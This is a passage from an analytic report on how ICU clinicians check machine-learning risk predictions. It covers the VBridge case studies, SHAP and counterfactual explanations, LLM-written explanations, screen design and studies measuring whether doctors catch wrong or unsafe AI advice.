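| Patient A's trace | 110 | 100 | 120 | 24 | 6.8 |
| Mean changed alone (impossible) | 95 | 100 | 120 | 24 | 6.8 |
| Every reading lowered by 15 | 95 | 85 | 105 | 24 | 6.8 |
| Every reading set to 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are both possible traces with a mean of 95, but a model could give them quite different risks. The question "What if the mean were 95?" therefore has no single answer until the doctor specifies how the readings would change.

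A better interface would let the doctor edit the readings and then recompute every feature from them. This would also help with a suspected artefact, such as patient B's last reading. If changing it to 105 hardly affects the predicted risk, the doctor can act on the prediction without settling whether the reading was real. If the risk falls sharply, the prediction depends on that reading, and someone should check whether it was real.

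### Which explanations clinicians prefer

A what-if result is close to a counterfactual explanation, which shows a change to the inputs that would have produced a different prediction. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared counterfactuals with contributions and with rules, in a study of 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems. The model predicted whether a ward patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It was a neural network that used measurements over time, so the study did not test explanations of aggregate features.

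Each participant saw five synthetic patients, all of whom the model had rated as high risk. Participants picked the five features they thought most important, then saw the three explanations in random order and could revise their choice after each.

- The contributions came from a method called Integrated Gradients, which scores every measurement against a typical patient's.
- The counterfactual replaced the patient's traces for a few vital signs or tests with another patient's, so that the risk fell below the threshold.
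- The rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the risk high, such as a heart rate above 92 and a breathing rate above 20 at a given time.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The last row of the table shows how many of the top five places they changed.

| Average result | Contributions | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
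| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It helped me understand the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the top five | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

After adjusting for differences between participants and cases, Brown and colleagues found that contributions scored 0.17 to 0.23 points higher on the three ratings, which are small differences on a scale spanning four points. When participants rated each type again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

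The contributions display included every feature from the other two explanations and showed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the others. Participants may have changed their top five more often with this display because they saw more features. There was no correct top five, so the changes could have been improvements or mistakes.

The preference for short lists was clearer. Of the 39 participants, 30 wanted only the most important contributions, and 32 of the 38 who answered wanted only the main conditions of a rule. A short list is reasonable at a bedside, but the software should group aggregate features by vital sign before shortening the list. Otherwise, a vital sign whose contribution is spread over four summaries may be left out.

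In a smaller Italian study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten doctors predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital. These doctors also liked SHAP, preferring it overall to a decision tree and a Bayesian network, a model built from linked probabilities. The emergency doctors were more divided, choosing SHAP in 44% of cases and the tree in 36%. One said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors already have in mind. Two doctors who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 on each tree. This speed is not evidence of good checking, because the ten doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions even though half were wrong.

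### When explanation methods disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman and colleagues showed 14 Australian ICU clinicians two such cases. In one, the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the main factor, while the second did not include it among its three factors. In the other case, both methods included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

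The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert itself was accurate. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it with everything else they knew. A senior doctor said different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. That is true of evidence about a patient, but these explanations were supposed to describe how one model had reached one prediction. The clinicians also tended to trust explanations that matched their own reasoning. Choosing between methods this way is risky, because a model may have reached its prediction for a reason no doctor would expect, and the more plausible explanation would then hide that reason.

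Explanations that change over time can be just as awkward as ones that disagree. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) tested 14 explanation methods on a neural network that predicted circulatory failure every five minutes. Each patient had 231 features at 2,016 time points, and the methods scored the importance of these values. For many methods, including versions of SHAP, the scores changed markedly from one prediction to the next, although the patient was in circulatory failure throughout. The SHAP methods also gave nearly all the importance to the current moment, so a doctor had little indication of how the problem had developed. Some other methods used later readings to explain earlier predictions.

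Yadav and Subbian favour methods that learn which parts of the trace to hide and that discourage abrupt changes in the scores. These methods produced smoother scores, but the researchers had designed them to, so the smoothness doesn't show that the scores describe the model more accurately. If the model reacts sharply to small changes, faithful scores should change abruptly too. The researchers also judged the results by eye, for two patients, and intended them for developers rather than doctors at the bedside.

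Scoring stretches of time instead of single readings can make such explanations manageable. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza et al., 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a trace. The number of stretches affected the quality of the explanation more than the method of choosing them, and stretches of equal length did better than most of the elaborate alternatives. A developer could therefore start with equal stretches and test several lengths.

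### Showing examples of the model at work

Some explanations describe a model's general behaviour instead of one prediction. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, present a method that picks a few short stretches of trace and shows what the model predicted in each. It looks for values outside the normal range, strong trends and sudden changes, then chooses examples that differ from those already picked.

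Three ICU clinicians used these examples to study a model that forecast heart rate. They noticed how it handled trends, oscillations and sudden events. One also correctly worked out that it relied heavily on the last three readings. Knowing this helps a doctor anticipate mistakes, since an artefact at the end of a trace could badly distort such a model's forecasts. But the clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever set of examples they saw, even one chosen at random. They also found it hard to understand particular decisions from examples alone, and asked to see the importance of each feature.

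Examples would suit training sessions before a hospital introduces a model. For a model that predicts complications, each example would need to include what happened to the patient, because the trace alone doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

### Explanations written by language models

Several teams now use language models to turn predictions into sentences. Whether doctors can check those sentences depends mainly on whether the language model is given each summary's contribution to the prediction or has to guess it.

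Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, gave a small language model each patient's data and predicted risk of death, but not the features' SHAP contributions to that prediction. They then compared the reasons the language model gave with the three features with the largest contributions. They scored the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If each list has three features and one is on both, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. Over 14 patients, the average score was 0.171, and in half the cases the lists had nothing in common.

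The team also tried a four-step process that included applying clinical guidelines. Its explanations referred to guidelines far more often (0.762 against 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1) and scored slightly higher for plausibility, but they described the model less well, as their overlap with the SHAP features fell to 0.077. The study used only 14 cases and a language model that is tiny by current standards. A stronger language model would write better explanations, but without the feature contributions, its account of why another model produced its estimate would still be a guess.

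Other systems do supply the contributions. *Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (2025) describes a prompt that combines them with the patient's details and statistics from other patients. Two experts checked the resulting text for invented facts and for agreement with SHAP. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) explained predictions of death in patients with acute heart failure, supplying clinical notes as well as the contributions. On measures meant to reflect human judgement, the written explanations scored 0.807 and plain SHAP output scored 0.558. However, the predictive model had not used the notes, so a sentence based on them would not explain the prediction, even if it were true and useful to a doctor.

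*Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes a tool for predicting pain after abdominal surgery. The tool's language model received only the predicted probabilities and feature contributions, with an instruction not to infer causes. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends recording the contributions and other facts on which each statement is based. Software could use this record to link each statement to its feature, and from there to the readings.

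Aggregate features need this link because a fluent sentence can misdescribe them. Given patient B's trend of 25.7, a language model might write that the heart rate "rose steadily", when it was flat until one false reading. A fixed template, such as "Trend of heart rate: 25.7 beats per minute per hour; raised the estimated risk", is duller but doesn't describe the shape of the trace.

### What a contribution can tell a doctor

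A SHAP contribution describes how a value affected the model's prediction, whether or not the value was right. Patient B's trend came from an artefact, but if it raised the estimated risk by 0.09, SHAP would still report that increase correctly. The doctor learns that the trend is worth checking, but has to open the trace to find the artefact.

The readings that VBridge highlights also need careful interpretation. P5 wanted to know whether the model had "captured" a sudden drop in the two-month-old's pulse. Most of the highlighted periods fell during bypass, and P5 thought the model should have taken the earlier drop into account as well. But the highlighting shows which readings influenced a feature, so P5 couldn't use it to determine what the model had taken into account.

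Contributions do not identify causes of illness, so the caution about changing creatinine in a what-if tool applies to them too. P2 and P6 were interested in features that lowered the predicted risk because these might help make future operations safer. But a short bypass, for example, may be associated with low risk because simpler defects take surgeons less time to repair. If so, hurrying a complex repair could do harm.

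P1's case shows how easily a clinician can form a medical belief from a contribution. After looking at the 11-month-old's records, P1 expected no complications, but the model predicted a high risk of lung complications. One of the largest contributions came from carboxyhaemoglobin, the form of haemoglobin that carries carbon monoxide. P1 had never used it to judge the risk of complications. By the end, P1 agreed that the child was likely to have complications and wanted to investigate carboxyhaemoglobin with colleagues. Cheng's team does not report whether the child became ill. The contribution was a reasonable basis for investigating further, but it showed only that the model associated the value with complications.

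## Laying out the screen so that readings and summaries are seen together

VBridge puts the list of features and the traces side by side, so a doctor can go from a feature's contribution to the readings behind it without opening another program. Whether this helps doctors check predictions better depends on what the screen marks, what it omits and what the doctor sees first.

### The VBridge screen, step by step

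Cheng and colleagues describe the screen as a doctor would use it when starting from the prediction:

1. Choose a patient and a type of complication. Five icons along the top give the model's answer for each type, orange for yes and blue for no. The doctor reads the child's profile and picks a comparison group.
2. Read the feature list. Each row has a value and a bar for its contribution, red if it raised the risk and blue if it lowered it. An arrow marks a value above or below the reference range. Clicking on the value opens two distributions, one for comparison patients who had complications and one for those who did not, with a line at this child's value.
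3. Open the trace behind a feature. A curve on the screen joins the feature's row to its trace, and moves with them as the doctor scrolls.
4. Compare the trace with the reference range, which appears as a pale blue band. Readings outside it are red. The doctor can shrink a trace to a strip containing only its out-of-range stretches, then stack several strips to see which vital signs went wrong together.
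5. Press "explain" to colour the influential periods orange. The orange is deeper where a period influenced several features, such as both the mean and the standard deviation of the pulse.
6. Look for anything else that was going on. A timeline has rows for laboratory tests, vital signs and chart entries, and columns for equal stretches of time. A darker cell contains more records, and a wider box inside it means that more of them were out of range. Selecting cells opens those records as traces.

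A doctor who prefers to start with the records begins at the timeline and pins anything suspicious. VBridge then marks the features computed from the pinned records, and a switch hides the other features.

| Part of the screen | What a clinician can check with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Which values moved the prediction most | Whether the readings behind them were real |
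| Linked trace | Whether a summary hides a jump or a brief event | Whether an odd reading came from the patient or the sensor |
| Reference range | Whether a value is unusual for similar patients | Whether it is normal for this child at this stage of surgery |
| Influential periods | Which readings a feature depends on | Why the model gave that feature weight |
| Timeline | What else happened at the same time | Anything that nobody recorded |

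### A pulse of 50 during bypass

In the first case study, P5 reviewed the model's predictions for the two-month-old, which were lung complications, cardiac complications and arrhythmia. He chose to look at the cardiac prediction because cardiac complications can have severe consequences. Surgery time and bypass time were at the top of the feature list. He had already noticed both in the child's profile and was pleased that the list matched his own observations.

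P5 turned next to oxygen saturation and lactate. Their contributions came mostly from their means, which were unusually low for oxygen and unusually high for lactate. He opened the traces because he wanted to know when each had become abnormal, which a mean doesn't show. Oxygen saturation was below the range for nearly the whole operation, which made him suspect a type of heart defect that sends poorly oxygenated blood around the body. Lactate was normal at first, began to climb after 2 p.m. and passed the top of the range after 3 p.m.

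P5 first thought that bypass had caused the lactate to build up. To test this, he used the timeline to bring up the vital signs from the same hours. He saw from the fall in pulse to 50 that bypass had begun at about 3 p.m. But lactate was already high at 3:11 p.m., too soon for bypass to be the cause, so he dropped the idea. The sudden drop in pulse at about 2:30 p.m., which he took for a rescue, seemed a more likely explanation.

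This is the best example of checking in the VBridge paper. P5 had a hypothesis, looked for data that could refute it, and dropped it when the data did so. He could not have done this with summaries, because a pulse of 130 for three hours and 50 for two has the same mean as a pulse that stays at 98 throughout. In the trace, someone who knows what bypass looks like can see the hours on the pump at once.

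The new explanation needed checking too. Lactate is measured in blood samples, and a line chart joins one result to the next. If the laboratory had tested samples at 2:00 and 3:11 and none in between, the line would start to climb at 2:00 whether the lactate rose before or after the pulse fell. The account also includes no confirmation of the rescue from an operation note or a colleague.

Moreover, P5 had tested a theory about the child rather than the prediction itself. Most of the orange lay within the bypass period, but he would have given weight to the earlier drop too. Although this part of the explanation didn't match his medical reasoning, he still called the prediction trustworthy. A pulse feature that depends mainly on the bypass hours may add little, since the model already had the bypass time as an input. P5 may well have been right to agree with the prediction, because the oxygen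 and lactate traces gave him other grounds for concern. He decided to watch the child more closely and to consider early treatment.

### A senior doctor changes her mind

In the second case, P1 examined a prediction that an 11-month-old would have lung complications. She began with the records. The profile looked normal, except that the child was young for the operation to close a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. The timeline showed that most laboratory results during surgery were in range. The traces of oxygen saturation, pulse and lactate also looked normal, but end-tidal carbon dioxide, the level at the end of each breath out, had been low for a long time. She concluded that complications were unlikely.

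P1 pinned these four traces and turned to the feature list to see what she might have missed. Carbon dioxide had raised the predicted risk considerably, and the other three had lowered it slightly. This matched her own reading of the traces, and she praised the explanation. She called a deeper orange stretch of the carbon dioxide trace the critical point but said she might need more context.

But the largest contributions came from features she had not considered: systolic blood pressure, carboxyhaemoglobin, and red cell distribution width, which measures how much red blood cells vary in size. The last two were above the reference range. P1 reasoned that a wide distribution could mean iron-deficiency anaemia, which would make the child more prone to lung infections. Heart surgeons pay little attention to this test, and she had overlooked it. She had no similar explanation for carboxyhaemoglobin,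 but saw that it peaked just after the abnormal carbon dioxide readings. By the end she agreed with the model's prediction.

Part of this was checking, because the red cell result was a real item in the child's record and P1 could explain from her own knowledge why it might matter. The rest looks more like persuasion. Carboxyhaemoglobin influenced her, although a peak that follows another abnormality is weak evidence of a link with complications. She is not reported to have opened the trace for systolic pressure, although it was among the three largest contributors.

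The arrows may also have misled P1. If the program used the reference range as published, which would flag most healthy children, "above the range" meant almost nothing. She could have checked this by clicking on each value to see where the child lay among patients without complications, but the account doesn't mention that she did.

It also matters that P1 disagreed with the model before she looked through its largest contributions for something she had missed. Such a search will usually find a reason to agree, because a child with hundreds of features nearly always has a few odd values. To test the prediction, she could also have asked how many children with similar red cell and carboxyhaemoglobin results had recovered without trouble.

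Neither account gives the child's outcome, so it is unclear whether P1 was right to change her mind or P5 was right not to. Both doctors had taken part in the pilot and the tool's development. The researchers were also on hand, and reminded P5 of the what-if function when he wondered what would happen if the surgery time were normal. Both cases ended with the doctor accepting a high-risk prediction. A case in which the traces led a doctor to reject one would have been more informative about whether doctors can check a prediction.

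Two other doctors from the pilot, P4 and P6, saw the results of these cases and then tried the tool. P5 and P6 suggested it could help junior doctors make more accurate diagnoses. That is doubtful without further testing, since P5 used his knowledge of what bypass does to a trace to interpret the pulse of 50 correctly.

### Other screens in intensive care

Doctors may trust a model less when they see the features it uses. In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024) tested screens for a model that predicts bacteraemia, or bacteria in the blood. Forty-seven critical care physicians from five Israeli hospitals each judged three cases. Every screen had the same traces on the right, but the table on the left differed between groups. One group saw the ten features that mattered most to the model, few of which clinicians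 normally use. The other two groups saw the measures that clinicians usually rely on, with normal ranges, and one of these groups had to type in the values first.

Physicians who saw the model's features rated their trust lower (P = .05) than those who saw familiar measures, but agreed with its predictions about as often. The features themselves may not have lowered trust, because only the familiar measures came with normal ranges. The analysis also adjusted for how relevant each physician found the information, which the choice of table was meant to change, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Since every prediction was accurate, the study can't show which table would have helped a physician reject a wrong one. A hospital shouldn't hide unfamiliar features to protect trust, because users have good reason to be wary of a model that relies on something odd.

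By contrast, a chart explaining the AI's advice improved clinicians' attitudes in a study of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 ICU clinicians to treat four patients, with the traces in view throughout. The clinicians had no AI for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third they also had a SHAP chart of five features, and for the fourth a chart comparing five treatments. On seven-point scales, they rated the feature chart 0.83 points higher than text alone for usefulness and 1.08 points higher for its effect on confidence. Yet they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with every version of the recommendation, compared with 33% when they saw none.

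Because the order was fixed, some of the higher ratings could reflect growing familiarity. Nobody knew the best treatment, and the researchers had picked cases where the advice departed from common practice, so low agreement was not a failure. The clinicians' behaviour is more useful to a designer than the percentages. Seven ignored the advice and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three either followed it completely or overruled it, depending on how sure they were. The largest group, twelve, negotiated. They might accept the advice on fluids but not on drugs to raise blood pressure, or postpone part of it. P5 did something similar when he accepted the model's use of oxygen and lactate but not its emphasis within the pulse trace. A screen with a single "agree" button would not record which parts a clinician accepted.

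Explanations also took effort to understand. One senior doctor expected the advice to rest on the pressure in the central veins, found a kidney test in the chart instead, and had to spend time guessing why. Eleven of the 24 said they would want to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help, and no arrangement of stored readings can replace such an examination.

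In their ventilator project, Jung and colleagues split the explanation between two screens. The first shows a warning about unusual inputs and a traffic light for the system's certainty next to the recommended settings. A button leads to the second, which has tabs for the inputs, their importance and a simplified rule. Both doctors and nurses liked the first screen, but the nurses doubted that they would open the second, so the team advises against putting necessary information only on the second screen. The doctors wanted to remove the rule because it could give users a false sense that they understood the model.

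None of these projects compared a screen with traces to one without. The bacteraemia and sepsis studies showed traces to everyone, and the ventilator study used mock-ups without patient cases. The projects give designers reasons to choose one layout over another, but they did not measure how many errors traces would help clinicians find.

### Linking a feature to its trace

In the final display that Barda and colleagues designed after the discussions in Pittsburgh, selecting a feature loads its trace and highlights the points used to compute it. VBridge instead highlights periods that it estimates to be influential. The better choice depends on the feature. For "creatinine has risen since its minimum", the calculation uses only two points, so the display can highlight exactly those. For a mean or trend, highlighting every reading used would cover the entire window, so the doctor needs some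 estimate of which readings mattered most.

A third approach is to draw the feature over the risk. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a display for kidney and pregnancy care that plots a patient's predicted risk across visits. When the clinician selects a feature, its history appears on the same graph, which makes it easy to see when the feature and the risk changed. But the model computes the risk partly from that feature, so a false reading would raise both lines, and seeing them rise together is not independent evidence that the patient is getting worse.

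### Traces first or score first

Some of the Zhejiang doctors preferred to judge the case themselves before seeing the model's answer, and some American doctors want the same. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) was a follow-up with 25 doctors training in critical care. One said, "I still want to look through first myself", and another would consider a flagged heart rate only on a second pass, if the patient wasn't improving. The bacteraemia simulation was designed for this order, with physicians reading the case and exploring the traces before they clicked a button to get the prediction.

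The argument for showing the score first is that it directs doctors' attention. A doctor with a full unit can't study every trace, and a warning about a child who seems well is useful only if somebody sees it. Hiding the score from a doctor answering an alert would also be pointless, since the alert has already revealed it.

In principle, VBridge lets doctors look at either the readings or the prediction first, but its five icons show the predictions at the top of the screen. One doctor, P1, still disagreed with the model, though another might have read the same traces differently after seeing an orange icon. A reasonable compromise is to hide the score behind a button during planned reviews but show it immediately in an alert. The alert should open on the trace behind the largest contribution to the score, so that the doctor sees readings before a list of reasons to agree with the prediction.

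### How many features

Designers have mostly chosen short lists of features. P5 set VBridge to show the top five features or groups, the sepsis chart had five features, and both professions in the ventilator study preferred a chart of seven to the full list. A short list is quicker to read and leaves room for traces. But features with small contributions can still reveal a problem, and a designer has to choose what to leave out before knowing what is wrong.

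Ranking by contribution may not be the best way to choose which features to show. Sivaraman and colleagues showed doctors which of a patient's features were typical of similar patients and which were unusual. The unusual features influenced doctors' reasoning, but the researchers saw no sign that the typical ones did. For one patient, the list included a history of heart valve disease, although the case notes said that a recent scan had found none. Four of the five doctors who saw this list looked for further evidence and decided that the valve problem had resolved. Five doctors are very few, but a designer of a checkable display would want a surprising item to prompt doctors to go back to the record, as this one did.

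The list could therefore show about five groups of features, ranked by contribution, and a separate line for unusual inputs, whatever their contribution. The separate line matters most when a false reading has lowered the predicted risk, because the doctor would otherwise see a low score and have no reason to open the trace.

### Marking missing, old and suspect values

VBridge colours a reading red if it lies outside the reference range, whether the cause is the child's condition or a sensor fault. It does not mark missing data, a limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge and plan to fix. In a strip that shows only out-of-range stretches, an hour without readings would presumably look the same as an hour of normal ones. A display meant for checking predictions needs to distinguish these situations.

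| Situation | What the screen could show | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal but credible reading | A red dot | The patient may need attention |
| Suspect reading | A dot of a different shape, and the feature with and without it | The clinician can see how much depends on it |
| No reading | A break in the line | A continuous line implies measurements that nobody made |
| Value filled in by software | A hollow dot labelled "estimated" | The model used it, but it is not evidence about the patient |
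| Old reading | The time since it was taken | A normal value from six hours ago may no longer hold |

For patient B, the row in the feature list might read "Heart rate trend: 25.7 beats per minute per hour; 6 of 6 readings measured; 1 suspect; 0 without it". The row is long, but it gives the doctor a reason to open the trace, which the trend figure alone does not.

The ventilator mock-up put a yellow clock beside any value older than a set limit, but the doctors wanted to decide for themselves what was out of date. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes an interface that simply prints the time since measurement next to each vital sign. This lets doctors judge each reading's age for themselves, which is useful because a limit that makes sense for heart rate would be far too short for a daily blood test. But a busy doctor may miss the number, so a hospital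 may still want a warning for readings that are too old for any purpose.

Doctors and nurses in the ventilator study also disagreed about what to display when all the inputs look normal. The doctors wanted the words "No Input Warning", while the nurses wanted the space left empty. Empty space makes a new warning easier to notice, but it could also mean that the software never ran the check. A small grey line with the time of the last check would show that it ran, without adding much clutter. The nurses asked for a way to acknowledge a warning, so that the next person could tell an old one from a new one. They also wanted to be able to correct a wrong value. If the software allows this, the screen should still show the original.

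### What fits into a ward round

Intensive care teams have little time to check a prediction against a patient's records. Respondents to *A Survey of Rounding Practices in Canadian Adult Intensive Care Units* reported a median of 11 patients a day and 15 minutes for each. *Structure and concept of ICU rounds*, another survey, reported an average of 4.3 minutes per patient. P5 estimated that finding records by hand takes 10 to 20 minutes, which would use up most or all of even a 15-minute visit. VBridge should be much faster, but Cheng and colleagues give no times for the two cases.

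VBridge makes five predictions for each child, so a unit with 11 children would have 55 to check. At three minutes each, that would take 165 minutes, almost as long as the entire median round in the Canadian survey (168 minutes). Longer rounds would not solve this, since respondents said that they tire the staff and cause them to miss information. A team therefore has to choose which predictions to check, and the obvious candidates are those that would change the child's care.

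Much of this work can happen before the morning round. In *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions*, researchers observed two ICUs for 35 hours and found that clinicians pieced together each patient's information on their own beforehand, then made decisions as a group. A full display with a timeline and linked traces suits the person preparing the case. The group needs a single view, readable within seconds, that shows the score, the few features that matter, the most relevant trace and any doubts about its readings.

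That view has to work at the bedside, because 72% of ICUs in the second survey reviewed the chart in the patient's room. Clinicians there can check a current reading by looking at the child and the sensor. They can't do this for the VBridge readings that come from the operating theatre, because those sensors have since been disconnected. The time to ask about a strange pulse in those readings is at the handover from theatre, while the anaesthetist who saw it is still in the room.

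## Testing whether clinicians catch wrong predictions

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a new display for a risk model. With the old display, they accepted 70% of the model's correct predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. With the new one, they accept 85% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. In a questionnaire, they would probably report more trust in the model, but they are no better at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

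A measure called d-prime (d′) makes this visible. Psychologists use it to separate how well people can distinguish two things from how willing they are to say yes. If H is the share of correct predictions that doctors accept, and F is the share of wrong predictions that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means doctors accept wrong predictions as often as correct ones.

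| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted (H) | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong predictions accepted (F) | 40% | 60% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 1.036 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The new display may still be worth having. If 10 of every 100 predictions are wrong, doctors make the right decision on about 69 of the 100 with the old display and about 81 with the new one, because they accept more of the correct predictions. They also accept six wrong predictions instead of four. But the hospital could have achieved much the same result by telling its doctors to accept the model's predictions more often.

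### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers use several other measures, and each has a weakness.

| Measure | Calculation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates | H and F, as above | Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on H |
| Switching and keeping | How often people who were wrong adopt correct advice, and how often people who were right resist wrong advice | Requires an answer before the advice |
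| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) | A high weight is good only when the advice is right |
| Youden index | Sensitivity + specificity − 1, for the clinicians' own predictions | Rises if they simply copy a better model |

Suppose a doctor puts a child's risk at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The doctor has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Researchers differ on how to score a doctor who moves away from the model's estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ignore the direction. A doctor who lowered the estimate from 20% to 10% after seeing the 60% would get a weight of 0.25, the same as one who raised it to 30%. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative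 decision-making within intensive care*, keep the sign, which gives −0.25 and is easier to interpret.

Different measures can also lead to different conclusions from the same results. Here, d′ is the same for both displays, but the difference between H and F falls from 30 points to 25. Researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they see the data.

### Biased models and heat maps

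In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, along with a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The team had deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.

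According to The Hospitalist, each clinician judged two cases with no AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | No explanation (231 clinicians) | Heat map (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

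The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the heat maps restored only about two of those points. This surprised Jabbour, because the team had made the bias easy to see. The maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, such as areas of low bone density in older patients. Most of the drop in accuracy came from lower specificity, as clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

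Vital-sign traces might make wrong predictions easier to catch than heat maps do. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the model, but the clinician has to guess how. With a pulse trace, a doctor can point to a false reading. But every clinician in the trial had the X-ray itself, and it did not protect them from the biased models. The trial was also an online survey, so nobody could examine the patient or ask a colleague.

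Heat maps may add little even when a model is mostly right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% accurate when a type of heat map was added to the predictions. The last gain was not statistically significant.

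### When people can see the formula

A doctor who knows the formula for a trend can work out how a false reading would change it. But in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team, people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its mistakes than people who could not.

The team recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments in which they estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, a formula that adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The formula used either two features or eight, and some participants saw it while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone judged the same apartments and, with one exception, saw the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

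The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was much too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States, gave the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people with one.

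Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although they followed it no more closely. Their better understanding of the model did not help them catch its wrong prediction for an apartment.

Two changes to the procedure helped. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The researchers suspect that people had overlooked the odd combination of rooms because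 the formula gave them too much to take in.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and an experienced doctor may be harder to distract. But a screen with contributions, reference ranges, formulas and linked traces also gives people a lot to take in. The results favour letting clinicians judge the records before they see the score, and marking unusual inputs rather than relying on clinicians to notice them.

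### ICU doctors and unsafe advice

A group at Imperial College London has studied how ICU doctors respond to AI advice on sepsis. In the first of these studies, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 ICU doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a chart of the most important features.

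The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour without the chart and 85 ml with it. The study included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether the chart would have helped doctors reject bad advice. How useful doctors said the explanations were was unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, which is another reason to doubt ratings.

Festor's team added unsafe advice and a more realistic setting. Thirty-eight ICU doctors each assessed six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses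 that the researchers had invented and specialists had checked.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. If stopping an unsafe recommendation counts as correct, these rates give a d′ of about 1.5, roughly twice that of the doctors in the invented example. That is encouraging, but the unsafe doses were meant to look wrong to most specialists, and a risk score too high because of one false reading may look reasonable.

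If 10 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved like this would stop about eight of the unsafe ones, but also 26 safe ones. A colleague can persuade a doctor to reverse a good decision. In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors who had stopped the recommendation agreed to let it through.

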